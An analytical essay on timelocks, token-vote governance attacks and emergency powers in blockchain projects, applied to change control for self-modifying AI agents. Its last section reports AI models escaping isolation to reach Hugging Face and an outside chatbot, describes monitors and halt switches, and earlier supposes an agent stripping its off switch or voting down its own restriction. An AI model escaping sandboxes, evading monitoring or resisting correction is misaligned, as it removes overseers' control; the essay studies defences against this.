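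The timelock caused only part of the delay in repairing Compound's fault, since review and voting would still have taken five days without it. Compound also lacked the faster emergency process that some of its competitors had. But the two-day timelock did not prevent the fault, and it delayed every attempt to fix it. The flaws at Nomad and Audius had gone unnoticed for much longer, so a somewhat longer timelock would probably not have led anyone to find this one either. The extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to run a test that exposed the error.

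### Repairs that have to wait

MakerDAO, which issues the digital currency Dai, had foreseen this problem when it launched a new version of its system with a delay of zero. Mariano Conti, its head of smart contracts, explained the reasoning in The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020). The engineers thought that a bug in the new system was much more likely than an attack through a vote, and a 24-hour delay would have held up any repair by at least that long. As the system ran without trouble, bugs would become less likely and the case for a delay would grow stronger.

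Conti's argument amounts to a comparison. A delay is worthwhile if

chance of a bad change × chance of catching it in time × loss avoided > chance of an urgent repair × loss per day × days of delay

A longer delay improves the chance of catching a bad change, but only up to a point. If nobody has looked after three days, a fourth may add little, while the harm from delaying a repair keeps growing. This trade-off also favours different delays for different kinds of change. MakerDAO's *Governance Pause Delay* describes a single delay for all ordinary changes, with exceptions that let voters freeze price feeds or forced sales of collateral without waiting.

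In February 2026, the lending service Moonwell had the same trouble as Compound. An approved change made it value a token worth about $2,200 at just over one dollar. An AI model had co-written the faulty code. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that the team noticed within four minutes, but correcting the price feed required a five-day vote and a timelock. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* puts the loss at $1.78 million.

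Phala sets a stricter rule for dstack, its framework for running approved code in secure hardware. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours for applications in production and one to four hours for others. The timelock is optional, but a team that adopts it must wait to remove versions from the approved list as well as to add them. If signers learn that a version is compromised, they can sign more quickly but can't skip the wait. Phala wants every change to be visible and open to review, so it advises teams to account for the delay in their plans for security incidents.

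For up to three days, the key service will therefore keep releasing keys to machines that start a version known to be compromised. The queue is also public, so attackers may learn from the scheduled removal which version to examine. The delay does prevent someone with stolen signing keys from immediately removing every approved version and leaving the application unable to restart. But for most applications immediate removal looks like the smaller risk, because that attack would interrupt the service, whereas a compromised version could leak secrets irreversibly.

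### Eighty changes at 48 hours each

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own harness, ran for 80 rounds. If an agent made 80 changes in sequence and had to wait 48 hours after each before starting work on the next, the waiting alone would take 160 days. With the shortest and longest delays that Phala recommends for production, 24 and 72 hours, it would take 80 and 240 days.

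Most of that waiting would not protect anyone, because experimental variants stay in the sandbox and only a version the operator deploys can affect users. Phala recommends a similar split for ordinary software, with a test copy that one person can change quickly and a production copy whose changes need several approvals.

The operator could therefore combine many rounds into one release and delay only that release. The table shows the effect on an 80-round run with a 48-hour delay, assuming that reviewers work throughout each delay and that delays do not overlap.

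| Rounds in each release | Number of waits | Total waiting time | Review time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 days | 48 hours |
| 5 | 16 | 32 days | 9.6 hours |
| 10 | 8 | 16 days | 4.8 hours |
| 80 | 1 | 2 days | 36 minutes |

Batching saves some work because reviewers can skip edits that a later round has undone. But they have to consider how the remaining edits interact, and an objection to one edit delays all the others. Correcting even a small mistake changes the code hash, so the corrected release must restart its wait. At 36 minutes a round, reviewers might read the code but would have little time to test it properly.

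Letting the waits overlap also saves time. OpenZeppelin's timelock lets a proposer name a predecessor, an earlier operation that must be done before the new one can run. An agent could submit a change every hour, with each change building on the previous one while it is still pending and naming it as its predecessor. The 80th would take effect 127 hours (a little over five days) after the agent submitted the first.

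The problem is then review rather than speed. Suppose reviewers need four hours for each change and work around the clock. They would finish reviewing the first 15 changes before those took effect, but every later change would take effect before its review was finished. Under a timelock, a change takes effect unless someone cancels it. If the operator instead required explicit approval for each change, the run would take about 13 days, because every change would have to wait for its review. The predecessor rule also means that cancelling the third change blocks the 77 after it. That is right for code that depends on the cancelled change, but it makes every cancellation disruptive, so reviewers may hesitate to cancel a change over a small fault.

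Some changes are much easier to delay than others. New weights and major harness releases suit a delay because operators seldom need them within hours and behavioural tests take time. A new line of instructions is easier to check, so a short wait while a reviewer is on duty might be enough. Changes to the program that tests or approves the agent's other changes should wait at least as long as those other changes, for the same reason that shortening a timelock's delay has to wait.

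New entries in an agent's memory need to take effect almost immediately. If a user tells a scheduling agent on Monday that Tuesday's meeting has moved, a 48-hour delay would keep the agent from using that information until Wednesday. An operator could still delay edits to the rules for what the agent stores.

### What leaving means

*An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber, 2026) uses a timelock to protect organisations that jointly run a contract without fully trusting one another. Each organisation tests a new version privately and votes on it. An organisation can withdraw its funds before the upgrade takes effect if the others accept a version that would harm it.

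A delay lets users leave only if they can withdraw before the change takes effect. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a seven-day queue for messages from Arbitrum, a blockchain built on Ethereum, to Ethereum itself. In May 2026 the queue would have given Arbitrum's emergency council time to respond if anyone had exploited a newly found flaw. But a user who can withdraw only through this queue can't leave before a change that takes effect in two days.

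Users also may not all be able to leave at once. In October 2021, people had lent $18.5 billion through Compound, and borrowers had taken $7.5 billion of it. If every lender had tried to withdraw during a two-day delay, about 40% of the money would have been unavailable until borrowers repaid it.

Users who withdraw their deposits can still lose money. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* describes an attack on the lending project BarnBridge in July 2026. Years earlier, users had given its contracts permission to move money from their wallets, and many had never revoked it. An attacker who gained control of the upgrade process used those permissions to take about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets.

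An agent's users could have the same problem. A person who stops using an agent but leaves it connected to their email and bank account is still exposed to its next version. To leave properly, they would have to disconnect those accounts, cancel any standing instructions and perhaps move their records to another service. They would also need the operator to delete what the agent remembers about them, and they usually can't check that this has been done. A company that has built its daily work around an agent may need weeks to do all this. Such users might find it more useful to stay on the old version for a while than to get two days' notice.

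Many of the people an agent affects aren't its users. It may screen their job applications, answer their complaints or send them messages that they take to be from a person. They get no notice of a change, and have no account to close or deposit to withdraw. A delay can protect them only if somebody with the power to cancel the change considers their interests. Change control for an agent therefore can't rely on people leaving before a change takes effect, as it can for a savings contract, where nearly everyone at risk has money in it and can take it out.

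### The risk in slow review

Tallam argues that "governance latency is itself a risk factor", because an edit's effects spread to an agent's other layers while reviewers deliberate, and undoing the edit then does not remove those effects. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and concludes that reviewers should keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing, even if a shallower layer is easier to read.

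In Tallam's experiment, restoring the self-description left about two-thirds of a shift towards quick, decisive answers in place. The experiment didn't compare early reversals with late ones, so it doesn't show how fast the risk grows. It also used only one family of models and five tasks.

The argument applies mainly to review after a change is live. A timelock holds the change back, so the running agent can't build on it during the wait, but the agent's memory keeps growing. If reviewers test a new harness with Monday's memory and the operator installs it on Wednesday, nobody has tested the combination that goes live. Tallam proposes comparing the agent's behaviour with a fixed baseline at regular intervals and raising an alert when the total departure becomes too large, even if each edit looked acceptable.

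A delay does the most damage when the pending change is a fix, because the faulty version keeps running in the meantime. At Compound, more tokens were exposed to the bug while the fix was pending. Similarly, an agent that stores 50 notes a day in its memory under a bad instruction would add 100 more during a 48-hour delay, and correcting the instruction would not remove any of them.

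## Votes on changes and the cost of buying them

With a multisig, a few chosen people approve changes. Many blockchain projects instead let everyone who holds their governance token vote on them. This is meant to keep a small group from deciding alone, but the tokens are for sale. An attacker with enough money can buy the votes to pass a change without stealing a key or deceiving a signer.

### From proposal to queue

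The lending service Compound passed the faulty Proposal 62 with no votes against it. Compound has used a voting contract named Governor Bravo, and Compound's documentation describes the voting steps.

1. Holders of COMP, the governance token, delegate their votes to an address. It can be their own or that of someone who votes for many holders. Tokens that nobody has delegated don't count.
2. An address with at least 25,000 delegated votes submits a proposal, which contains the exact calls the contract will make.
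3. A voting delay of two days gives people time to review it.
4. The contract then takes a snapshot, a record of how many votes each address has at that moment. Tokens bought afterwards carry no weight in this vote.
5. Voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if it has a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. This minimum is the quorum.
6. Anyone can then queue the proposal in the timelock, and anyone can execute it two days later. Until then the proposer can cancel it. So can anyone else, if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000.

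The last rule stops a proposer from selling their holdings before the change takes effect. The 25,000 votes needed to propose were worth about $1.2 million in July 2024. Other projects set a much lower threshold. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* reports that it took 11 minutes to put such a proposal to the holders at Moonwell, a lending service.

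### What a majority costs

An attack can pay if enough votes cost less than the assets those votes control. Under rules like Compound's, the attacker needs

votes needed = quorum, or votes against + 1, whichever is larger

and the basic test is

ratio = value the vote controls ÷ cost of the votes needed

A ratio above 1 is a warning. The attacker may still fail to withdraw the money, or may recover part of the cost by selling the tokens afterwards.

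Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos group of networks, failed this test badly. It had gone into maintenance mode in June 2026, but its token holders could still vote to take over applications on it. On 22 September someone spent about $20,200 on tokens and passed a proposal that gave them control of two of these applications, Astroport and Drop. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* puts the assets in their contracts at $9.5 million. That is about 470 times what the tokens cost, so the attack was worth trying with even a 1-in-470 chance of success.

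The operators of Neutron and of the main Cosmos blockchain halted both networks, which kept about 80% of the money from the attacker. The attacker still got away with $1.8 million, 89 times the cost of the votes. The halts would have had to keep back 99.8% of the money to make the attack unprofitable. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, gives the proposal's title as "AI Agent Takeover", but neither Toon nor White reports that an AI agent took part.

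A project in decline is especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. Buyers price a governance token mainly on what they expect the project to earn, so the price can collapse while the contracts still hold other people's deposits. A healthy project can also become vulnerable. ENS, the naming service, warned that its treasury was growing while the share of its tokens delegated to voters was falling, so control might eventually cost less than the treasury was worth.

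### Compound's Proposal 289

In May 2024 a large holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound to put 92,000 COMP into goldCOMP, their own investment product. Holders turned them down, and a second attempt failed in mid-July. They then requested 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, in Proposal 289. It passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). ForkLog's *Compound Community Suspects Governance Attack* reported that only 57 addresses voted.

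Many of Compound's regular delegates called this an attack. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, who advised Compound on security, had found a series of accounts that withdrew COMP from the exchange Bybit and delegated it to new addresses. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues put the total at 325,000 COMP, equal to nearly half the votes in favour. They suspect the failed July proposal was bait, meant to show how many votes the opponents could muster.

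The terms also worried people. Only the Golden Boys' multisig could withdraw money from the investment, so Compound's holders could vote to recall it but would then have to trust the multisig's signers to comply. The signers could also choose who voted with the deposited tokens, so executing the proposal would have raised the bloc's voting power from about 6% of all COMP to 11% and made its next proposal easier to pass.

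On the other reading, the vote was legitimate. The bloc bought tokens on the open market, published its proposal and won under the existing rules. Humpy called talk of stealing "wrongful & misleading", because the arrangement allowed only a limited set of actions with the money. A multisig member who hadn't known about the vote called the group self-serving, but said they would be surprised if it meant any harm.

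The two sides mostly agreed about how the bloc had won, but disagreed about whether a majority may send shared money to a vehicle that it controls. The attack reading is more convincing because of the bloc's sole control over withdrawals and the extra votes. This holds even if Humpy meant to return the money at a profit, since capture doesn't depend on motive.

The case also shows that the basic test can overstate the cost of buying votes, because buyers still own their tokens afterwards. At about $48 a token, the votes in favour were worth $32.8 million, so the ratio was only 0.73 and the proposal looked too expensive to be a theft. But COMP fell by nearly 7% in the following day, a loss of about $2.3 million on a holding of that size. If that loss is the real cost, the ratio is about 10. Selling the tokens would probably push the price down further, which would lower the ratio. Still, a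 project can't assume it is safe just because its tokens cost more than its treasury holds.

### How Compound settled it

An hour after the vote, the developer Arr00 submitted Proposal 290, which would have given Compound's community multisig control of the timelock. The multisig could then have installed a new voting contract that ignored the bloc's main delegate, as The Defiant's *Compound agrees to distribute 30% of reserves to COMP stakers* explains.

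The timing mattered because the bloc could also vote on Proposal 290. Compound took its snapshot of voting power 13,140 blocks, or nearly 44 hours, after a proposal was submitted. Proposal 289 had to wait 48 hours in the timelock. The snapshot for Proposal 290 would therefore have come at least three hours before the bloc could receive the 499,000 COMP, so the bloc could not have used those tokens to vote on it.

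The head of Compound's growth team offered a compromise, and Humpy accepted it and cancelled Proposal 289. Compound agreed to create a staking product, in which holders who lock up COMP receive a share of 30% of the service's reserves each year. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that Compound's holders would control the product. The bloc stood to gain from it in the same proportion as everyone else who locked up tokens.

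Compound could bargain with Humpy because Humpy held a large amount of COMP and stood to lose if the project failed. The Neutron attacker had spent $20,200 on tokens in a project already in decline and had no such reason to compromise.

### Two wallets

Abracadabra is the project behind MIM, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. In September 2026, it proposed to shut down. According to White, two wallets voted on the proposal.

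According to the proposal, $900,000 backed 22 million MIM, or about four cents each. This left out about $8.3 million in treasury assets that project-controlled wallets had moved in July without explanation. In June, another vote with very low turnout had given control of the project to a new group, which promised to revive it.

White doesn't report any vote buying at Abracadabra, but with so few voters, a buyer wouldn't have needed many votes. Low turnout also weakens review. If thousands of people had considered the proposal, someone would have been more likely to ask about the missing $8.3 million before the vote.

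### Which defence stops which attack

Feichtinger and colleagues surveyed attacks on DAOs and sorted the methods into bribery, control of tokens, exploiting how people use the system, and flaws in code. Real attacks often combine these methods. Neodyme, a security firm, describes a three-month attack in 2023 on Synthetify, an inactive DAO with an underpriced token. The attacker first sent spam proposals to see whether anyone reacted, then passed a malicious proposal that looked like more spam. Nobody voted against it.

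Each defence deals with only some of these methods.

| How the attacker wins | Example | What helps | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows votes for a single transaction | Beanstalk | A snapshot taken before voting opens | Borrowing tokens for longer, or buying them |
| Acquires votes just before the deadline | Neutron, apparently | An early snapshot, or extra time after a late surge | Acquiring them earlier |
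| Builds up a large holding | Compound | A high quorum and organised opposition | Outspending the opponents |
| Counts on nobody voting | Synthetify | A quorum, or standing votes against | Buying enough to exceed both |
| Disguises the proposal | Tornado Cash | Review, and approval by code hash | Deceiving voters who don't check |

A snapshot takes little work to add and blocks some attacks completely. Whale Alert reports in *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) that the Neutron attacker staked the tokens 12 minutes before a fast-tracked vote closed. If so, a snapshot at the start of the vote would have given those tokens no weight. The attacker could have bought them before the vote began for about the same price, but opponents would then have had the whole voting period to respond. As a further safeguard against large voters, OpenZeppelin's standard voting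 code can keep a vote open for a minimum time after it reaches quorum.

A quorum sets a minimum price of passing a proposal with bought votes. Compound's quorum of 400,000 votes was worth about $19 million in July 2024. Votes against Proposal 289 raised the price to about $30 million, because the bloc supporting it needed more than 633,636 votes to win. A project can't keep raising its quorum, though, because a quorum above normal turnout blocks useful changes along with harmful ones.

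Time to review and vote helps only if opponents turn out. Compound's holders had two days of review and three days of voting, and had already seen two similar proposals. Opponents gathered about 50,000 more votes than they had against the July attempt, but still lost by 48,555. The largest holders, mainly exchanges and investment firms, generally don't delegate their tokens, some for legal or security reasons and others because they aren't interested.

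After an audit in 2024, ENS delegated 4 million of absent voters' ENS tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals. An attacker would have to outvote those tokens even if few other holders took part. alextnetto.eth and colleagues, whose firm did the audit, say that one address had been buying ENS almost daily for 382 days and had accumulated 1.5 million tokens. Compound's holders later gave the community multisig the power to cancel malicious proposals. According to Compound, that power lapses unless the holders renew it.

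### Letting token holders govern agents

Several proposals would apply this kind of voting to AI agents. In *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents*, Chaffer and colleagues propose ETHOS, a framework in which a shared registry would list agents and classify them by risk, and DAOs would help oversee them. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which an agent plans its work, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would split these roles among separate bodies and send disputes to a "Judicial DAO".

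A similar split would suit self-modification because it would keep an agent from judging its own changes. But Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is promoting the design and its token, and Ruan's evidence is a worked example on paper instead of a running system. Ruan also acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet establish when participants should accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

Very little of this is in use. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects related to AI agents. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance. The researchers read the 44 descriptions that mentioned it in the same sentence as an agent.

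| What the description meant | Projects |
|---|---|
| Token holders vote, and the agent is only the product | 23 |
| Rules limit what an agent may do | 11 |
| Agents take part in governance themselves | 10 |

The 11 projects that set rules for agents, 1.3% of the total, come closest to change control. The survey also looked for adaptive governance, in which agents study past votes and recommend changes to the voting rules. Companies advertise it, but Shen and colleagues found it "in no deployment we could verify".

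These counts could be too low, because a project may govern its agents without mentioning it in a short description, and the classification left out 441 projects that had public code but no token. They could also be too high, because a project that advertises governance may never have held a vote. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reviewed 118 academic papers and found only isolated work on AI in blockchain governance, with no common account of its security.

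The basic test gives a strong reason for caution. Shen and colleagues found that the median token in their survey had a total market value of $234,397. Suppose the holders of such a token can approve new code for an agent, and 100 users have each let the agent spend up to $5,000. The vote then controls up to $500,000. If the holders of 10% of the tokens vote against a malicious update, an attacker needs slightly more than 10% to pass it. At the market price, that would cost about $23,400, roughly 1/21 of the money the vote controls. Buying that many tokens would push the price up, but it would have to rise more than twentyfold to remove the profit.

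Per-user spending limits would reduce the value at stake, as would requiring users to renew old permissions before new code can use them. Both work at any token price. They don't help when the harm isn't financial, such as when an update copies users' emails, because that harm has no obvious value to use in the test.

Even an honest vote may not protect an agent's users. Token holders profit when an agent earns more, so they might approve a version that pushes paid products or keeps more personal data. Voters would also have to judge frequent changes that specialists find hard to assess. At Compound's pace, voting separately on the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would take 560 days, so holders could realistically vote only on major releases and on the rules for testing.

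### Voters that can copy themselves

Voting agents could help with low turnout. A holder who never reads proposals could delegate to an agent that reads all of them, which would make it more expensive to win a vote that nobody else is following. Autonolas, one of the ten projects in which agents take part in governance, offers such a delegate.

An agent can gain votes by copying itself if each registered agent has one vote, and registering copies costs little. If each token carries one vote instead, copying gains nothing, because an agent that divides 1,000 tokens among ten copies still has 1,000 votes. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations under ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents an identity on a blockchain. On the Avalanche blockchain, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each, which would have given them about 1,800 votes in total at one vote per agent.

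Limiting each address to one agent wouldn't solve this, because creating an address is also cheap. On BNB Chain, nearly 265,000 addresses had registered an average of 1.2 agents each, and the researchers think many of these addresses were throwaways created in the hope of free tokens. They suggest requiring a deposit or proof that a distinct person is behind each registration. Their figures don't include any votes cast by copied agents.

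Counting tokens avoids that problem, but copies of an agent can still distort a vote. If thousands of holders delegate to agents running on one model, their votes may all reflect its errors, as with reviewers that share a model. Copies could also spread token purchases across many new addresses, which would make a growing bloc harder to spot than the one at Compound.

The conflict of interest is clearest when an agent can vote on changes to itself. An agent that earns money could buy its own governance token and vote down an update that would restrict it. Barring it from such votes would work only if the ban also covered its copies, its successors and anyone voting on its behalf. Zhu and Wang's proposed registry of control roots could support such a ban. But most token votes accept any address, whoever controls it, so a project that wanted the ban would have to give up anonymous voting.

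## Emergency powers to stop or change a system

A vote at Compound takes a week, but a thief may need only minutes, so many projects let a small group act in an emergency without waiting for a vote or a delay. The group may be able to pause the system, cancel a pending change, or install new code immediately. These powers expose users to very different risks, although people often group them together as "emergency powers".

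| Power | What it does | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops some or all of the system's functions | Lock users out, including those trying to withdraw |
| Cancel | Removes a pending change from the queue | Block every change, including repairs |
| Install new code at once | Replaces the implementation with no waiting period | Take the money |

The power to install new code is the most dangerous because it includes the other two. New code can switch off any function or bypass the queue, and it can also send users' deposits to whoever wrote it.

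### Beanstalk's emergency route

Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum, issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar and let depositors vote on changes. Most proposals went through a standard process. According to Halborn, a faster function called emergencyCommit let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how an attacker used this route on 17 April 2022. The attacker had deposited some of Beanstalk's own tokens, which let them submit a proposal to hand over the project's assets. After the 24 hours, they took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Otherwise the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so lenders can offer huge sums without security. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts this loan at over $1 billion.

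The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk. Because emergencyCommit measured voting power at that instant, the deposit gave them more than two thirds of the votes. They passed and executed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan, all in one transaction.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. Halborn gives a total of $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The difference is probably mostly Beanstalk's tokens, which lost their value in the attack.

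The attacker met the waiting rule as well as the majority rule. The 24-hour wait began when the proposal was submitted, when it probably had little support, and the rules required no wait after the vote. A day's delay between approval and execution would have given the team time to respond to a billion dollars' worth of sudden votes. The developers paused Beanstalk and shut off voting, but only after the money was gone. A pause has a better chance of stopping slower thefts, such as those at Drift and Nomad.

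Beanstalk had commissioned an audit from the security firm Omniscia. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the exploited code differed from the code it had audited. Beanstalk's developers disputed that account.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Other projects let a committee, whose members are named in advance, install code immediately. One of the best documented is Arbitrum's Security Council. Arbitrum One is a rollup, a blockchain that processes transactions itself but records the data and results on Ethereum, where contracts hold its users' deposits. Holders of its governance token, ARB, vote on changes, and *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out what the council may do without a vote.

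The council has 12 members, who hold the keys to a multisig. Any action needs nine signatures.

| Route for a code change | Who approves it | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal | Token holders | 42 days |
| Routine upgrade by the council | 9 of 12 members | About 18 days |
| Emergency action by the council | 9 of 12 members | None |

The 18-day delay consists of eight days of waiting on Arbitrum, about seven for a message to reach Ethereum, and three more on Ethereum. It gives users who object time to withdraw their money before an upgrade takes effect. In an emergency, the council can install any software upgrade immediately. The constitution reserves this power for "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in the blockchain, and requires the council to publish a full explanation afterwards.

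Both council routes need the same nine signatures, so the council decides whether users get 18 days' warning or none. Token holders can cut back or abolish the council's emergency power, but only through an ordinary proposal, which takes six weeks.

Token holders have more regular influence through elections. They elect six members each year, so a full term lasts about two years. A candidate in a contested election needs support from at least 0.1% of eligible tokens to reach the final round, and the Arbitrum Foundation removes anyone who fails its legal checks. The final vote lasts three weeks. Votes cast in the first week count fully, and the weight of later votes falls steadily to zero by the end, so buying votes at the last minute would achieve little.

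Since nine members must agree, any four can block an action. The constitution therefore advises voters not to elect more than three people linked to one organisation. Token holders can remove a member early if turnout is high enough and five sixths of the votes cast are in favour. Nine council members can also remove a colleague. Arbitrum's *Security Council Members* asks members to keep a separate hardware wallet for this role, take part in security drills and be available in an emergency.

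### When a council may bypass the exit window

L2BEAT, an organisation that rates rollups, has published a standard for such councils. Its *Stages Framework* sorts rollups into three stages. At Stage 0, a few people or companies are largely in control.

At Stage 1, anyone outside the council who starts an upgrade must give users at least seven days to leave. A council can bypass this exit window if it has at least eight members and needs 75% of them to agree. Its members should come from different organisations and countries, and the project must publish their names or pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts several keys belonging to one organisation as a single key.

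Arbitrum's threshold of nine signatures out of 12 is exactly 75%. According to Code4rena, the council could once approve routine upgrades with seven. After L2BEAT revised its requirements in December 2023, Goverland published a proposal put to Arbitrum's voters that would make the council meet the new requirements. The constitution now requires nine signatures for every action.

Stage 2 lengthens the exit window to 30 days, even for changes that token holders have approved. The council may act at once only on bugs that the contracts can detect. For example, if a rollup's contracts accept mathematical proofs of two contradictory results, there must be a bug, and nobody has to trust the council's judgement that one exists.

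Most projects fall well short of this. IPTF cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 blockchains built on Ethereum allowed instant upgrades, with no exit window for users to withdraw first.

A rollup at a higher stage isn't always safer. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe rollup that qualifies for Stage 2. Limiting a council's powers improves security only once its members pose more danger than the bugs they might need to fix.

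### The KelpDAO freeze

In April 2026 a thief stole $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by ether, and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, or nearly a quarter of the amount stolen.

The council's report confirms the freeze but dates it to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April. That must be a day late, because The Block published its article before 1:30 a.m. on the 21st. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the date as 20 April.

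The council carried out what was widely called a freeze by upgrading a contract, not by using a pause. Arbitrum explains that the council upgraded a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a message in the name of any address. The council then sent one in the thief's name, which moved the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it, and restored the contract's original code. All three steps happened in a single operation.

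The argument for the action is that it worked and a slower response would have failed. An ordinary proposal takes 42 days, and the thief could have moved the money at any moment. Arbitrum acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity and said the operation affected no other users. The council also left the decision about releasing the money to the token holders.

In the discussion that followed, supporters and critics mostly agreed that the outcome was good but disagreed about the power it had revealed. Robby Greenfield, a forum member, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that dealt with Arbitrum's contracts on Ethereum. Others asked what counted as an emergency, whether the authorities had to request a freeze, and what would prevent misuse.

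One reply praised the council for acting within a narrow scope, but the council's power is broader than this one operation. Removing the function afterwards restored the old code, but nine signers can add it again whenever they like. The constitution's example of an emergency is a vulnerability in the blockchain, whereas this theft came from a weakness in a bridge while Arbitrum itself was working normally. The words "such as" leave room for other emergencies, but the council itself decided that this was one.

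L2BEAT's Stage 2 would have prevented the freeze, since a theft from another project isn't a bug that Arbitrum's contracts can detect. Users would have been safer from the council, but the thief would have been free to move the $71 million. A better contract rule can't both protect users from the council and stop the thief, because a contract can't distinguish a thief's address from anyone else's. Someone has to make that judgement, and once people have moved a stranger's money, they can expect requests to do it again.

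### How OpenAI halts and releases models

AI companies face a similar choice between acting quickly and limiting who can act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. It followed a July incident in which an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

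OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When that job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

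The check is outside the job's own program, so it works even if the researcher who wrote that program never included a way to stop it. A self-modifying agent that rewrites its harness could remove an off switch inside the harness, deliberately or by mistake, but it would still need permission for the model's next output.

OpenAI uses one model to monitor another's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, the monitoring model can alert someone or pause the job itself, without an order from staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

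An incident on 20 September shows why the automatic route is useful. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's document, says that an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. That is over 250 times as long as Control Room needs. If staff took as long to decide again, a faster switch would save very little time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a frontier model has reached the internet.

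A halt can take much longer to lift than to order. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. For wider decisions about safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group make recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee. All three are within OpenAI or its foundation. At Arbitrum, by contrast, outsiders who hold enough tokens can vote to remove the people with emergency powers.

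OpenAI requires a safety review of both a model and its safeguards before each expansion of the model's use, first from isolated research to staff use and then to public release. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Public release requires more tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models. A model that hasn't passed its review stays at its current stage however long it waits, unlike a change queued in a timelock, which can take effect once the delay ends.

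### The cost of a quick stop

OpenAI's arrangement follows a common rule for emergency powers, that stopping a system should be quick and changing it should be slow. A mistaken halt usually wastes some time, while a mistaken change can irreversibly lose money or leak secrets. Phala's framework breaks this rule because signers must wait as long to remove a compromised version as to add a new one.

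The rule suggests requiring fewer signatures to pause a system than to install code. The table applies the binomial formula to 12 key holders. It assumes that each has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a 20% chance of being unreachable when an emergency starts, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can use the power | Chance that too few members are reachable |
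|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 46% | Effectively zero |
| 3 of 12 | 2% | Less than 0.001% |
| 9 of 12 | Less than 1 in a billion | 20.5% |

Requiring nine signatures makes sense for installing code, because users could lose everything in a theft. For a pause, the one-in-five chance of failing to act with nine signatures is hard to justify, and three signatures look much better. One signature is quicker still, but with 12 keys, a thief has nearly an even chance of getting one. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, still suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, so that the others have time to act. This is reasonable only because the delay ends by itself, since a thief who could renew it could keep withdrawals paused indefinitely.

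A pause can also defeat the exit window. If withdrawals stop while an upgrade is waiting in a timelock, the timer keeps running but nobody can leave:

usable exit window = delay before the upgrade − time withdrawals are paused

If an upgrade is delayed for seven days but withdrawals are paused for five of them, users have two days to leave before it takes effect. An indefinite pause leaves them no time, however long the delay. The Cosmos Hub's halt after the Neutron attack similarly held up honest users' transactions along with the thief's.

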